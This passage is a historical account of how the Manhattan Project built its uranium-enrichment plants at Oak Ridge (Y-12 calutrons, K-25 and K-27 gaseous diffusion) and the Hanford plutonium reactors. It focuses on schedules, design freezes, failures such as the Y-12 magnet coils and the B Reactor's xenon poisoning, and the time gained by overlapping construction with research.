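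Each separator still produced very little. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) puts the practical limit for an industrial separator at a beam current of about 100 milliamperes. Only 0.72 per cent of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, so a beam of that strength delivers at most 0.15 grams of it a day. A thousand such beams, running for a year without stoppages or losses, would yield about 55 kilograms, enough for two of the bombs that planners had in mind in December 1942, at 25 kilograms each.

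### Racetracks, Alpha and Beta

Since large magnets were expensive, the engineers made the tanks share them. They stood the tanks on edge and alternated them with magnet coils around a closed oval called a racetrack. Atomic Archive's *The Y-12 Electromagnetic Plant* describes 48 gaps in each racetrack with two tanks per gap, or 96 tanks. Early in 1943 the planners expected to need ten buildings with two racetracks each, or 1,920 tanks in total. This was close to the 2,200 cells that Lewis's group had thought necessary for 100 grams a day.

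The gas that neutralised the beam also made it less pure. Some uranium-238 ions hit gas molecules, lost energy and curved into the pocket meant for uranium-235, but with less gas the beam became unstable. According to Smyth's official account, reproduced by the Nuclear Weapon Archive as *Electromagnetic Separation Of Uranium Isotopes*, settings that made uranium pure enough for a bomb in one pass reduced the yield to almost nothing. The Berkeley group reluctantly accepted a second stage, which Gosling calls unanticipated. Alpha racetracks would enrich natural uranium to between 10 and 20 per cent uranium-235, and Beta racetracks would enrich that product to bomb grade.

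Beta had much less material to process, so its tanks were half the size, with a radius of two feet instead of four and a magnetic field about twice as strong. Halving the radius also halved the gap between the beams. Most of the uranium in a run missed both pockets and ended up on the walls. In an Alpha tank this was only natural uranium, but in a Beta tank it was the product of weeks of Alpha work, so every Beta tank had a water-cooled steel liner from which chemists could recover it. Tennessee Eastman, the Eastman Kodak company that ran the plant, chose rectangular Beta tracks of 36 tanks, partly because they were easier to maintain.

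### Building ahead of the drawings

Groves authorised the plant on 5 November 1942 on condition that the design of the first units be frozen immediately. (Parkins dates the freeze to late 1943, but this must be a mistake, because the first racetrack was being tested by then.) Berkeley's prototype of the production unit started up in April 1943, too late to affect the basic design but early enough to give the engineers six months of testing and training before the first racetrack was ready. Smyth admitted that the plans rested on "shrewd guesses rather than on adequate research". He thought the gamble was safer than rushing a reactor would have been, because the tanks were largely independent and later ones could be better than the first.

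The Boston engineering firm Stone & Webster began digging on 18 February 1943. According to the Manhattan District's history of the construction, the only approved plans on the site that day were the foundation drawings for the first Alpha building. Atomic Archive's *Construction of Y-12* describes builders working faster than blueprints could be supplied and manufacturers struggling with last-minute design changes. By April the plan was for three Alpha buildings with five racetracks and one Beta building with two, all to be running by the end of the year.

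Work on the Beta building began before it had formal authorisation, according to Atomic Archive. The District dates the start to 15 May and lists the building in the April plan, so the building had probably already been planned when work began and lacked only formal approval.

Fixing the layout early caused trouble at the third Alpha building. Test borings had missed a bed of shattered limestone under the site. By May the positions of the other buildings depended on this one, so the engineers would not move it. Labourers dug the clay out of the crevices by hand, washed the rock with fire hoses and poured a concrete mat over it.

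The District called the first building a "guinea pig". Crews spent a long time there working out how to install equipment that often arrived in the wrong order, and training specialists who could then move on to the next building. One of the slowest jobs was grinding the heavy castings for the magnet coils. After testing the first magnet, the engineers relaxed the specification and cut out much of this work.

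Groves was stricter about improvements that might delay the work. He refused to let Lawrence add another set of iron pieces to sharpen the focus of the beams. Meanwhile, the designers at Berkeley tried 71 types of ion source and 115 types of receiver, and the engineers put the successful ones into later units.

A small building at Y-12 housed one experimental unit of each stage. The builders called it the pilot plant, but the District conceded that it was never far enough ahead of the main plant to be more than a place for development and training. The Alpha test unit was ready on 5 August 1943 but would not run because of rust and scale in the distilled water that cooled its control equipment. Consultants had the piping changed there and in all similar installations, and Tennessee Eastman took over the unit two weeks later.

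### The magnet failure

The first racetrack was ready for trial on 1 November 1943, but many problems appeared immediately. Atomic Archive's *Shakedown at Y-12* lists leaking tanks, failed welds, faulty circuits and frequent mistakes by new operators. Some tanks moved as much as three inches out of position, severely straining their vacuum pipes. The builders found that the magnets were forcing back-to-back pairs of tanks apart, and fastened the tanks in place.

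The magnet coils were a more serious problem. Circulating oil cooled them, and current was leaking from their silver windings to the ground. By 4 December several coils had failed and the Army had appointed a committee of experts. The committee traced the short circuits to moisture in the oil and the insulation, and to rust, mill scale (the flaky crust that forms on hot-rolled steel) and other dirt in the oil lines. Groves arrived on 15 December and shut the racetrack down.

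The committee wanted every coil to go back to the manufacturer, Allis-Chalmers in Milwaukee, for cleaning and rewinding. Crews at Oak Ridge took apart and cleaned all the oil lines in the building. They worked around the clock, seven days a week, and installed coils meant for the fifth racetrack. The operators got the first racetrack back around the first week of March 1944, which agrees with Parkins's statement that the failure caused a four-month delay.

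The plant as a whole lost less time than that because a second racetrack was almost finished in the same building. The crew pumped heated oil through its lines, dried and filtered the oil, and raised the current in the coils gradually. The second racetrack started up in mid-January 1944 according to Atomic Archive, or in late January according to the Manhattan District.

Atomic Archive and Parkins both blame the lack of a pilot plant. This is fair for many of the faults, but less clearly so for the coils. A longer trial of a full-size magnet would probably have revealed how badly dirt and moisture affected it. However, the dirt came from this building's pipes, and a clean pilot plant might have run well. There had been a warning in August, when rust and scale in a different cooling circuit stopped the test unit. The engineers corrected the water piping throughout the plant, but they did not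 impose strict cleaning rules on the oil lines until the coils had failed.

### Output in 1944

Alpha 2, the second racetrack, ran badly at first. All its tanks worked for at least short periods, but electrical parts failed faster than the maintenance crews could replace them. By the end of February it had produced about 200 grams of uranium enriched to 12 per cent, enough for samples for Los Alamos and the first Beta feed. This contained 24 grams of uranium-235, which averaged well under a gram a day over four to six weeks. By the Lewis group's estimate, 96 tanks should have yielded more than four grams a day, even counting each two-beam tank as only one cell.

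The first four Alpha racetracks did not run together until April 1944, four months late, and their output was still well below expectations. The Beta building had opened on 11 March, but its beams separated the isotopes so poorly that the engineers had to redesign the equipment completely. Chemists also recovered so little of the enriched uranium at first that the losses, Parkins recalls, threatened the whole project.

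Most of the operators were young women from rural Tennessee with no scientific training, but in Parkins's judgement they became much better with practice at running the calutrons than the laboratory staff from Berkeley. The job required patience, because the current depended on many settings that no theory could predict. Physicists could diagnose problems with the beam by watching its pale blue glow through a window in the tank. More than a hundred people from Berkeley moved to Oak Ridge to find faults and teach, and they and Tennessee Eastman reserved one section of the plant for testing modified equipment.

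The plant gained four racetracks of an improved design, Alpha II, between July and October. Each tank had four beams instead of two. A potential of 70,000 volts drew more ions out of the source, and a second electrode then slowed them to the speed 35,000 volts would have given them, so that the magnet could still bend them round the same circle. These tanks performed much better than the Alpha I type once they worked, but the large porcelain insulators that supported the ion source kept failing, which reduced production for months until the supplier improved the porcelain. According to the District's history, the racetracks also burned out electronic tubes faster than trucks could deliver replacements, so crews built storage sheds against the walls.

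A good Alpha II run lasted seven to ten days and ended when the beam had worn away the graphite in the uranium-238 pocket. The charge Parkins gives for such a run implies that each beam carried about one gram of uranium-235, so a tank could deliver roughly four grams at best. Smyth dates large-scale operation to the winter of 1944–45, when other plants had begun to supply slightly enriched feed. By July 1945, Y-12 had nine Alpha and six Beta racetracks with a total of 1,080 tanks. Parkins's figure of 1,152 for late 1944 probably includes two Beta tracks completed only after the war.

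### Copying before the first copy had run

The District's dates show how long different racetracks took, counting from the day work began on each building.

| Racetrack | Building begun | Ready for the operators | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha 1, first trial | 18 February 1943 | 1 November 1943 | 256 |
| Alpha 1, rebuilt | 18 February 1943 | About 3 March 1944 | About 380 |
| Alpha 2 | 18 February 1943 | Late January 1944 | About 340 |
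| Alpha 6, the first Alpha II | 2 November 1943 | 17 July 1944 | 258 |
| Beta 1 | 15 May 1943 | Mid-March 1944 | About 300 |
| Beta 3 | 20 October 1943 | 10 September 1944 | 326 |

The District was proud of the Alpha II buildings. Alpha 6 came into service about four months faster than the rebuilt Alpha 1 because crews did not have to rebuild its magnets. They had got Alpha 1 to its first trial in almost exactly the time Alpha 6 took. The work was easier the second time because the coils arrived complete and already filled with oil, a rectangular layout had replaced the oval, and the crews knew the job. The larger building and more complicated machine may have used up the time this saved. The second Beta building took longer than the first, but the District had put it on a gentler schedule.

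Alphas 7, 8 and 9 followed Alpha 6 within eleven weeks. Groves had authorised this extension in September 1943, before any racetrack had run, and digging started the day after Alpha 1's first trial began. If he had waited until Alpha 1 worked properly in March 1944, and construction had then taken the same 258 days, Alpha 6 would have been ready in mid-November instead of July. Copying early therefore saved about four months on that part of the plant.

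It was also riskier than Smyth's description of nearly independent units suggests. The tanks had separate controls, but all 96 in a racetrack shared one magnet, and every Alpha I racetrack had the same kind of oil-cooled coil. If the builders had finished all five racetracks at once, dirty oil could have ruined the coils in all of them. Because the builders finished the racetracks weeks or months apart, the crews could clean and dry the later ones before switching them on and take spare coils from a racetrack that was not ready for them.

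Alpha II was only partly a copy of Alpha I. Its coils benefited from the lessons of Alpha I's magnet failure, and the District's records show no second failure. Insulators in the new high-voltage source, which no Alpha I racetrack had used, held back production in 1944.

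## The gaseous-diffusion plant and its missing barrier, 1943–1945

While crews at Y-12 were repairing their first magnets, other contractors were building K-25, the much larger gaseous-diffusion plant, at the western end of the Oak Ridge site. According to the Manhattan District, K-25 needed about 7.5 million square feet of porous metal barrier, or some 170 acres. Builders poured the first foundations for its main buildings in October 1943, before any factory could make usable barrier in quantity.

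### What one stage can do

A barrier separates isotopes only if its holes are about as narrow as the distance a molecule travels between collisions. Gas flows through wider holes as a stream, carrying both isotopes together. The finished barrier had billions of holes per square inch.

At a given temperature, light and heavy molecules have the same average kinetic energy. If the light ones have mass m₁ and speed v₁, and the heavy ones m₂ and v₂, then m₁v₁² = m₂v₂². This is where the factor of 1.0043 for uranium hexafluoride comes from:

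v₁/v₂ = √(m₂/m₁) = √(352/349) = 1.0043

Molecules reach the holes at a rate proportional to their speed, so natural uranium, which is 0.71 per cent uranium-235, comes through at 0.713 per cent at best. Fluorine has only one natural isotope, which helps because several isotopes of different masses would blur the small difference between the two kinds of molecule.

The full 0.43 per cent applies only to the first trace of gas that gets through. As light molecules leave, the gas behind the barrier becomes poorer in them, and so does the gas that follows. If a fraction f passes through in all, the average gain is:

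0.0043 × ((1 − f)/f) × ln(1/(1 − f))

K-25 let half the gas through at each stage, which reduces the gain to 0.0043 × ln 2, or 0.30 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent uranium-235 requires a 1,240-fold rise in the isotope ratio, which at that rate takes ln(1,240)/ln(1.0030), or about 2,400 stages, even with perfect barriers. Real barriers require more stages because some of their holes are too wide and some of the enriched gas drifts back through before the pumps can remove it.

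Each stage consisted of a tank holding the barrier, a cooler, two pumps and a control valve. One pump sent the enriched half of the gas up to the next stage, and the other half went back to the stage below. Fresh gas entered about a tenth of the way up the cascade. Enriched product came out at the top and depleted waste at the bottom.

### Why a cascade has to settle

Since each stage sends half its gas up and half down, a molecule moves through the cascade almost at random. With perfect barriers, a molecule containing uranium-235 moves up on 50.15 per cent of its passes and down on 49.85 per cent. It therefore gains one stage, on average, in about 335 passes, and needs some 800,000 passes to climb 2,400 stages. The climb would take nine days at one second a pass, or more than six weeks at five seconds a pass.

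These times are only illustrative, but they show why barrier quality mattered. With a barrier half as good, the plant would need twice as many stages, and a molecule would need twice as many passes to climb each one, so the cascade would take four times as long to settle. If operators drew gas from the top too early, they would get weakly enriched material and slow the build-up.

The most efficient cascade would be widest where the fresh gas enters and narrower at every stage away from it. Pumping capacity in such a cascade would fall from more than 22,000 cubic feet a minute at the feed point to less than 2,000 at the top, according to the design volume of the Manhattan District's history. Nobody could make pumps in thousands of sizes, so the designers settled for four standard sizes and divided the plant into nine sections.

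### From 600 stages to 4,600, and then to 2,892

In mid-November 1942 the programme's scientific chiefs approved a pilot plant and a diffusion plant of only 600 stages, which would have roughly doubled the natural share of uranium-235. Within a month, Lewis's review led to the 4,600-stage plant for bomb-grade uranium, at about $150 million, though $100 million is also cited.

The M. W. Kellogg Company, an engineering firm, began designing the plant on 14 December 1942 and set up a subsidiary, Kellex, to do the work in secret. The contract did not require a guarantee that the plant could be designed, built or operated successfully. To calculate the fee, the two sides assumed that the job would take thirty months, until June 1945. By spring 1944, the estimated cost of Kellex's contract, which covered design and equipment but not construction, had passed $250 million.

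In August 1943 Groves asked Kellex what plants producing 5, 15, 36.6 and 90 per cent uranium-235 would cost and when they would be ready. On 18 August the Army chose 36.6 per cent. Above that level the engineers would have needed flat barrier plates instead of tubes, and a new kind of pump whose shaft ran on a cushion of gas. Stopping there let them concentrate on one family of machines and expect some enriched uranium much sooner, but another plant would have to finish the enrichment.

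The lower target also shrank the design by 37 per cent, from 4,600 stages to 2,892, of which 2,622 were above the feed point and 270 below it. That is close to the 39 per cent cut expected in theory. Reaching 36.6 per cent means multiplying the isotope ratio by about 80, which would take some 1,470 perfect stages instead of 2,400.

### Building from the outside in

Surveyors started work at the site of the power station in May 1943. The station had to come first because Kellex wanted to test a group of six stages in April 1944 and needed at least one generator running by March.

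The main process buildings covered more than 40 acres of uneven ground. The engineers filled the hollows with thin layers of earth, controlling the moisture and rolling each layer hard enough to support the buildings. The usual method would have been to set thousands of columns of different lengths on firm ground, each needing its own design. The construction volume of the Manhattan District's history calls the choice to use fill "major and serious", because wet weather could have stopped the work, but filling turned out to be faster and cheaper than using columns. Crews poured the first foundation concrete on 21 October 1943 and began putting up steel on 19 January 1944.

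The plan was to start the plant in pieces. As soon as six stages were ready, crews would run them as a mechanical trial, so that any changes could be made to as many of the remaining machines as possible. Next they would run a whole building. Then they would open a part of the plant just large enough to produce 0.9 per cent uranium-235, and add the rest in four steps. This partly answered Conant's objection that a diffusion cascade delivers nothing useful until all of it is running, because slightly enriched gas, though useless in a bomb, could serve as feed for another plant.

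### The change of barrier at Decatur

Two researchers at Columbia, Edward Norris and Edward Adler, had developed the very fine nickel mesh barrier on which these plans relied. Laboratory samples suggested that it would be good enough. In 1943 the Houdaille-Hershey Corporation, a maker of car parts, set up a pilot line in Decatur, Illinois, and agreed to mass-produce the barrier. Its existing plant was too small, so another contractor built a government-owned factory there. The barrier factory, like K-25, was under construction before anyone had shown that the process would work in bulk.

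The mesh was brittle and its quality varied from piece to piece, but K-25 needed acres of uniform barrier that could survive handling, welding and a corrosive gas. By the autumn of 1943 Clarence Johnson, an engineer at Kellex, had made a rival barrier from nickel powder, a material that Bell Telephone Laboratories was also investigating for the project.

Urey, who directed the Columbia research, opposed switching to the powder barrier. The Norris–Adler barrier had far more research behind it, and the Decatur factory was being equipped to make it. Starting again with a process that had produced only small samples might delay K-25 until it could no longer affect the war. Kellex's engineers thought the Norris–Adler barrier might never become reliable, in which case the factory's head start would not help. They expected the powder barrier to be stronger and easier to make consistently. British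 scientists who reviewed the plant that winter thought the powder barrier would probably be better eventually, but that the Norris–Adler barrier might be ready sooner because people understood it better.

Groves sided with Kellex. On 16 January 1944 the Army dropped the Norris–Adler barrier and cancelled an order for equipment to make it. The District gave "inordinate manufacturing difficulties" as the reason. Houdaille-Hershey then had to re-equip the factory for the new process, while Carbide and Carbon Chemicals, the company that was to operate K-25, coordinated the many other firms involved. Three days after the decision, steelwork began at Oak Ridge on buildings that would be useless if the second barrier also failed.

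Until then the project had worked on more than one barrier at once, as it had with enrichment methods. But it had only one barrier factory, and equipping it for the powder process meant giving up the mesh. Kellex had the stronger case if the mesh could not be fixed. Months of effort had not fixed it, though nobody can say whether a few more months would have.

Mass production of the new barrier took ten months to achieve, so it began around November 1944. Kellex's schedules show that the plant as a whole slipped by much less.

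| Uranium-235 content | Date set in August 1943 | Date set in September 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 per cent | None | 1 January 1945 |
| 5 per cent | 1 June 1945 | 10 June 1945 |
| 15 per cent | Mid-July 1945 | August 1945 |
| Highest grade | Late August 1945 (about 36 per cent) | September 1945 (under 30 per cent) |

The Army changed the barrier after the first schedule, but the second schedule moved the date for 5 per cent uranium by only nine days. K-25 first produced 0.9 per cent material about two months late but reached the higher grades on or before the dates set in September 1944.

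The change of barrier caused little delay because the buildings were not ready either. Crews made a trial run of the first complete process building in June 1944, and the operators accepted the first building for service on 20 October. If good barrier had been in stock that June, K-25 might have started up to four months earlier. That is probably the longest delay the change caused, assuming that the Norris–Adler barrier would have worked.

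### Machines for a corrosive gas

Uranium hexafluoride corrodes most metals and reacts with moisture to form solids that would clog the barrier. Most of the plant ran below atmospheric pressure, so any leak would draw in damp air. The engineers therefore needed corrosion-resistant surfaces and almost perfect seals on thousands of machines.

Nickel resists corrosion by the gas, but the country did not have enough to build the whole plant from it. In Detroit, Chrysler built the converters (the tanks that held the barrier tubes) and nickel-plated most of their inner parts. Bart Laboratories found a way to plate the inside of steel pipes by using the pipe itself as the plating tank, turning it slowly while the plating solution rushed through it. Allis-Chalmers made the pumps from steel faced with nickel.

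The pump shafts were harder to seal. One early design, a sleeve around the shaft, tended to seize and destroy itself when the pump stopped. It also could not withstand the full pressure difference between the atmosphere and the gas inside. Kellex adopted a seal made of discs, which did better in both respects. Dry air surrounded the whole system so that even a leak would let in little moisture.

Dirt was as dangerous as damp, so workers cleaned the equipment almost to operating-theatre standards and then treated it with fluorine, which left a protective film on the metal. Builders closed off the areas where fitters were joining pipes, filtered the air, and kept vacuuming and mopping. Y-12 had lost its magnets because of dirty pipes, and K-25's designers made cleaning part of the plan from the start.

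Kellogg built a ten-stage pilot plant in Jersey City that was due in mid-1943 but did not run until the spring of 1944. Since there was no barrier for it, the engineers fitted perforated tubes, which reproduced the flow of the gas but separated nothing. The cascade did show that such machinery could be made airtight and kept clean, and people who later ran K-25 trained on it. The seals gave trouble at first, but less often as the crew gained experience.

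Because design and manufacture overlapped, the engineers had to correct some parts in mid-production. Carbide wanted the coolers in separate units outside the converters, where they would be easier to repair. Kellex refused because the change would have disrupted deliveries, but it redesigned the cooler so that mechanics could test and seal off a leaking tube without cutting the converter open. By then Chrysler had built nearly 900 converters of one size with the old cooler, and production switched to the new type.

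Other equipment turned out to be unnecessary. Uranium hexafluoride arrived purer than the planners had expected, so the operators never used the distillation system built to clean it. They also found ways to do without the rooms in each building for recovering gas from machines under repair. These losses were small compared with what the Army would have lost if the barrier had failed.

### What overlapping the work saved and risked

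K-25 began producing enriched uranium in March 1945. Operators added sections through the spring and summer, and the last of the 2,892 stages started up in August.

| Period | Task probably on the critical path | What went ahead meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| December 1942 to August 1943 | Fixing the plant's size and top enrichment | Power station and railway begun |
| August 1943 to January 1944 | Earthworks and foundations | Work on both barriers, orders for machinery |
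| January to November 1944 | Re-equipping Decatur and making barrier | Steelwork, piping, trials of six stages in April and a building in June |
| November 1944 to March 1945 | Fitting, leak-testing and fluorine treatment, with some pumps still to come | Training of operators |
| March to August 1945 | Adding sections and letting the cascade settle | Production from the sections already running |

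The barrier may not have been the only bottleneck in 1944. Allis-Chalmers was also late with the pumps, and its revised schedule ran to March 1945, four months after the barrier reached mass production. Even if the barrier had been delivered much earlier, at least part of the plant would still have lacked pumps.

If the Army had put off all site work until it chose the final barrier in January 1944, and construction had then gone at the same speed, the first enriched uranium would have come nearly eight months later than it did, towards the end of 1945. If the Army had waited until Decatur was mass-producing barrier, K-25 would have started in the second half of 1946. Overlapping construction with barrier development therefore saved between eight and seventeen months, depending on how much proof a more cautious builder would have demanded.

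The Army risked nearly the whole plant on the second barrier. If it had failed, the power station and railway would have kept some value, but the converters, pumps and process buildings had hardly any other use. The risk was greatest in the second half of 1944, when most of this equipment was on order or in place and the barrier factory at Decatur had not yet reached full production. Staged trials protected the Army against mechanical faults but could not show whether the barrier would work.

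### K-27, a plant made from known parts

In January 1945 the Army told Kellex to start engineering a new upper section for K-25 that would reach a much higher enrichment. By 3 March the planned section had grown from 1,008 stages to 1,440. On 16 March the Army cancelled it after comparing what K-25 and Y-12 could each do. On 31 March the Army authorised K-27, a 540-stage plant that would take in both natural uranium and K-25's waste, enrich them slightly and feed the result to K-25.

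K-27 was an almost strict replication. Its nine process buildings copied one already standing at K-25, and the designers allowed only changes that were unavoidable or brought a clear benefit without slowing construction. They used an improved form of the barrier and better plastic for the valve seats. Workers broke ground on 3 April, three days after approval, and Kellex had issued detailed building schedules by the end of the month. The District reports that the work stayed on or ahead of schedule. Most completion dates now depended on deliveries of heavy electrical equipment, which had nothing to do with the diffusion process.

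K-27 came into operation around the start of 1946, nine or ten months after approval. K-25 had taken about 27 months from Kellogg's contract to its first enriched uranium. Much of the difference came from not having to repeat design and development. Construction itself sped up less, since K-25's first building had taken 12 months from foundation concrete to acceptance.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of replication, because K-27 had less than a fifth as many stages as K-25 and could draw on a trained workforce and existing workshops and power supply. On the other hand, the war ended less than five months after builders broke ground on K-27, which removed the main reason to hurry.

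## The plutonium reactors at Hanford, 1943–1945

K-27 was a copy of a plant whose machinery already worked, but at Hanford DuPont began digging the foundations of its second and third plutonium reactors before the first had run. DuPont designed the first, the B Reactor, to produce 250 megawatts of heat. Voices of the Manhattan Project's *B Reactor* puts this at more than a million times the power of Fermi's pile in Chicago, the only reactor running when design began.

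### From uranium to plutonium

A Hanford reactor was a stack of graphite 36 feet high, 36 feet wide and 28 feet deep. Aluminium tubes ran through it from front to back. Operators pushed short cylinders of natural uranium, called slugs, into the tubes, and river water flowed around the slugs to carry off the heat. The neutrons that the chain reaction could spare turned uranium-238 into plutonium in three steps:

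uranium-238 + neutron → uranium-239 → neptunium-239 → plutonium-239

Uranium-239 decays into neptunium-239 with a half-life of about 24 minutes, and neptunium-239 decays into plutonium with a half-life of a little over two days, so nearly all the plutonium has formed within a few weeks. DuPont needed about four tonnes of uranium to get one kilogram of plutonium.

The slugs also contained fission products, the fragments of split nuclei, which were so radioactive that nobody could go near a used slug without heavy shielding. Operators pushed the slugs out of the back of the reactor into deep water and stored them for several weeks while the shortest-lived fragments decayed. They then dissolved the slugs and extracted the plutonium chemically.

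When construction began, chemists in Chicago were studying twelve ways of separating the plutonium, according to Lenfle. DuPont chose a method in which a solid formed in the tank and carried the plutonium out of the solution. By dissolving the solid and repeating the process, operators reduced the radiation from the product to about a hundred-thousandth of its original level.

They did all this by remote control in windowless concrete buildings 800 feet long. The tanks and pipes stood in thick-walled cells that nobody could enter once the first used slugs had arrived, so engineers made every major part removable by an overhead crane. The crane's driver sat behind shielding and looked through a periscope. Raymond Genereaux, who managed the separation plants, had the operators install the equipment with the crane, as if the cells were already radioactive. Crews then ran the process with water,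 with chemicals, with fresh uranium and with traces of radioactive material before they put in any slugs from the reactor. The first separation plant began work on 26 December 1944 and the second on 13 April 1945.

### Research, design and construction together

DuPont's semiworks at Oak Ridge, codenamed X-10, had a small graphite reactor and a chemical separation plant. According to Nuclear News (2018), DuPont was to design the semiworks and the Metallurgical Laboratory was to check the design and be responsible for the physics and chemistry, though in practice DuPont was in charge.

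According to the design volume of the Manhattan District's history (1946), the Hanford design "proceeded generally abreast of process development". The dates show how much the different kinds of work overlapped.

| Work | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Research at the Metallurgical Laboratory | Spring 1942 | Still going on in 1946 |
| Design of the Hanford works | 1 February 1943 | March 1945 |
| Construction of X-10, up to the reactor's start | 2 February 1943 | 4 November 1943 |
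| Construction at Hanford | March 1943 | 31 March 1945 |
| Work on sealing the slugs for the first load | Summer 1943 | September 1944 |
| Construction of the B Reactor building | 10 October 1943 | 13 September 1944 |
| Plutonium production at X-10 | November 1943 | January 1945 |

Other sources give earlier dates for the start of the B Reactor. Griffin and Sharpe (1999), in *Hanford B Reactor Building Hazard Assessment Report*, give 7 June 1943, and Gosling says crews broke ground for its water-cooling plant on 27 August. These dates probably refer to work on the surrounding site, because DuPont's designers did not release the plans for the reactor itself until 4 October, and surveyors marked out the excavation six days later.

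X-10 started up less than four weeks after that, early enough to influence how crews built the B Reactor. Designing Hanford without waiting for X-10 was the bigger gamble. If DuPont had waited until X-10 was running to begin the design, and the rest of the work had taken just as long, the B Reactor would have started up at the end of June 1945 instead of in September 1944.

The graphite work shows how useful the pilot reactor was. After building X-10, the engineers decided that Hanford should machine its own graphite. Each reactor needed about 100,000 blocks, laid to within five thousandths of an inch. The workshop began with graphite for a small test reactor at Hanford, before the B Reactor needed any. Its first method was far too slow, according to the Manhattan District's construction volume (1946), so the crews set up an assembly line of converted woodworking machines, each adjusted for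 one operation.

### Water instead of helium

A coolant has to carry off heat without absorbing too many neutrons. Physicists measured how many neutrons a reactor could spare by its reproduction factor, k, which is the average number of neutrons in one generation of the chain reaction for each neutron in the previous one. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Helium absorbs practically no neutrons and does not corrode metal. DuPont chose helium in November 1942, believing that it could finish a helium-cooled design soonest.

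Eugene Wigner's group in Chicago argued for cooling the reactors with water. Wigner calculated that water would reduce k by about 3 per cent, and was confident that the reaction would survive the loss. Others had reason to doubt this until December 1942, when Fermi's pile gave a higher k than expected. Helium was looking harder to use, and the Manhattan District cites the danger of leaks from a high-pressure gas system and the difficulty of getting large blowers quickly. Wigner's group sent DuPont drawings of a water-cooled reactor in January 1943, and in February the company stopped all work on helium.

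The designers also considered reactors that used heavy water, enriched uranium, uranium hexafluoride or molten bismuth. There was not enough heavy water, and nobody had the 40 pounds or so of uranium-235 or plutonium that an enriched reactor would have needed. They rejected diphenyl, an organic liquid, because it might freeze or turn into larger molecules. The Army had three kinds of enrichment plant built, but the reactor types were compared only on paper. Fermi's measurement of k had removed much of the doubt about water, while no comparable experiment had shown which enrichment method was best.

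Work had already started at X-10 when DuPont chose water cooling for the Hanford reactors. The X-10 reactor was much less powerful and needed only air cooling, so it was a poor model for them. Engineers could not use it to test how fast-flowing water would affect aluminium. X-10's separation plant, however, was a true pilot plant.

Engineers set up a laboratory at Hanford to study corrosion, but soon discovered that a film built up on the metal and could restrict the flow of water. Before the B Reactor started, they had worked out how to treat the water and scour the tubes with a fine abrasive earth. DuPont also built a plant at one reactor to remove minerals from the water, and equipment at all three to remove dissolved gases, but neither turned out to be necessary.

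The choice of site simplified the cooling system. The designers had planned to recirculate the water, partly because they expected a reactor to take a large share of an ordinary river's flow. The Columbia was big and cold enough for them to use the water once, hold it in a basin while some of its radioactivity decayed, and return it to the river. They installed refrigeration for the summer at the second and third reactors, but saved time by leaving it out of the B Reactor, which would start in the autumn.

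### Sealing the slugs

Water cooled the reactors, so every uranium slug needed a watertight can. Uranium reacts with water to form a much bulkier compound. A single split can could block the flow in its tube and force operators to shut down the whole reactor, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Exploring the Reactor*. A full load was about 70,000 slugs, so a failure rate of just one can in 10,000 would have meant about seven failures per load. Each can also had to touch the uranium all over, because heat would build up behind any gap.

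The Manhattan District (1946) says in its volume on operations that from the summer of 1943 until the summer of 1944, all available technical staff at Hanford and on the Chicago laboratory's project were trying to can the slugs. For many months they made little progress. They tried several kinds of coating, but these stuck poorly or were porous. The crimped and welded seams on X-10's cans were not good enough for Hanford.

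In the spring of 1944 the staff concentrated on bonding the slug to the can with molten metal. The Grasselli Chemical Company in Cleveland developed a process in which workers dipped the slug in a series of molten metals and pressed it into a can containing a little molten aluminium-silicon alloy. The alloy filled the gaps and set. Workers then welded on the cap under argon, using a technique from General Electric.

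The process worked, but at first most of the cans failed inspection. In August, Hanford's engineers lowered the temperature of one of the baths, and the proportion of acceptable slugs rose from a few per cent to more than 75 per cent. In September they stopped using the presses and had workers put each slug into its can by hand beneath the surface of the molten alloy, which raised the proportion above 90 per cent.

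Inspectors tested the bond between each can and the uranium inside by spraying the can with a white waxy film and heating its surface. Where the bond was sound, the heat passed into the uranium and the film stayed solid, but the film melted over any gap. The inspectors then left the cans in high-pressure steam for 40 hours to find leaks.

As a fallback, DuPont ordered a complete load of slugs in cans without the metal bond, and moved a canning line from the Quality Hardware Company to Hanford to finish them if necessary. These slugs would have shed heat less well, but they might have let the reactor start. DuPont never needed them, because by mid-September there were enough bonded slugs for the first load. Workers later stripped most of the unbonded slugs and canned them again.

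Loading of the B Reactor began on 13 September, the day the construction crews handed it over. The slugs were ready only just in time, and another few weeks of bad cans would have meant starting late or using the inferior slugs. No cans failed in the reactor's first weeks of operation.

### How xenon stopped the B Reactor

A chain reaction started in the dry reactor when operators had loaded 400 tubes. With water flowing, they needed about 834, because the water absorbed neutrons. They stopped loading at 901 tubes and began production at 10.48 p.m. on 26 September 1944. At 1.40 the next morning they raised the power to nine megawatts. Within a few hours it was falling, although nobody had ordered a reduction, and by early evening the reaction had stopped. "The reactor went dead, just plain dead!" the physicist Leona Woods Marshall recalled, as quoted in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B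 Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*.

The staff looked for water leaking into the graphite and for impurities in the cooling water, and found neither. The reactor started up again the next morning, but the chain reaction faded again when they raised the power.

The cause was xenon-135, a gas that fission produces, usually through the decay of iodine-135. About six or seven of every hundred fissions lead to an atom of it. Half of any iodine-135 turns into xenon-135 in between six and seven hours, and half of the xenon decays in about nine hours into caesium, which does not matter to the reaction. Until it decays, the xenon absorbs neutrons about 70 times as readily as any material then known, by the Manhattan District's estimate.

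A newly started reactor has no xenon. Iodine builds up over the first hours and turns into xenon, so the loss of neutrons keeps growing long after the operators have set the power. They can compensate by pulling out the control rods, which also absorb neutrons. When the rods are out and the loss is still growing, k falls below 1 and the chain reaction stops. Fission no longer produces iodine, the remaining xenon decays over the next day or so, and the reactor can start again.

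The effect depends strongly on power. Suppose xenon atoms decay at a rate d and neutrons destroy them at a rate a, which rises with the density of neutrons. The share of the xenon that absorbs a neutron is then:

a / (a + d)

Almost all the xenon in a low-power reactor decays harmlessly, but in a high-power one nearly every xenon atom absorbs a neutron before it can decay. X-10 had been running for almost eleven months without anyone noticing the problem, and its staff could not find it even when Hanford asked them to look. Walter Zinn found it near Chicago by running another experimental reactor at full power for twelve hours.

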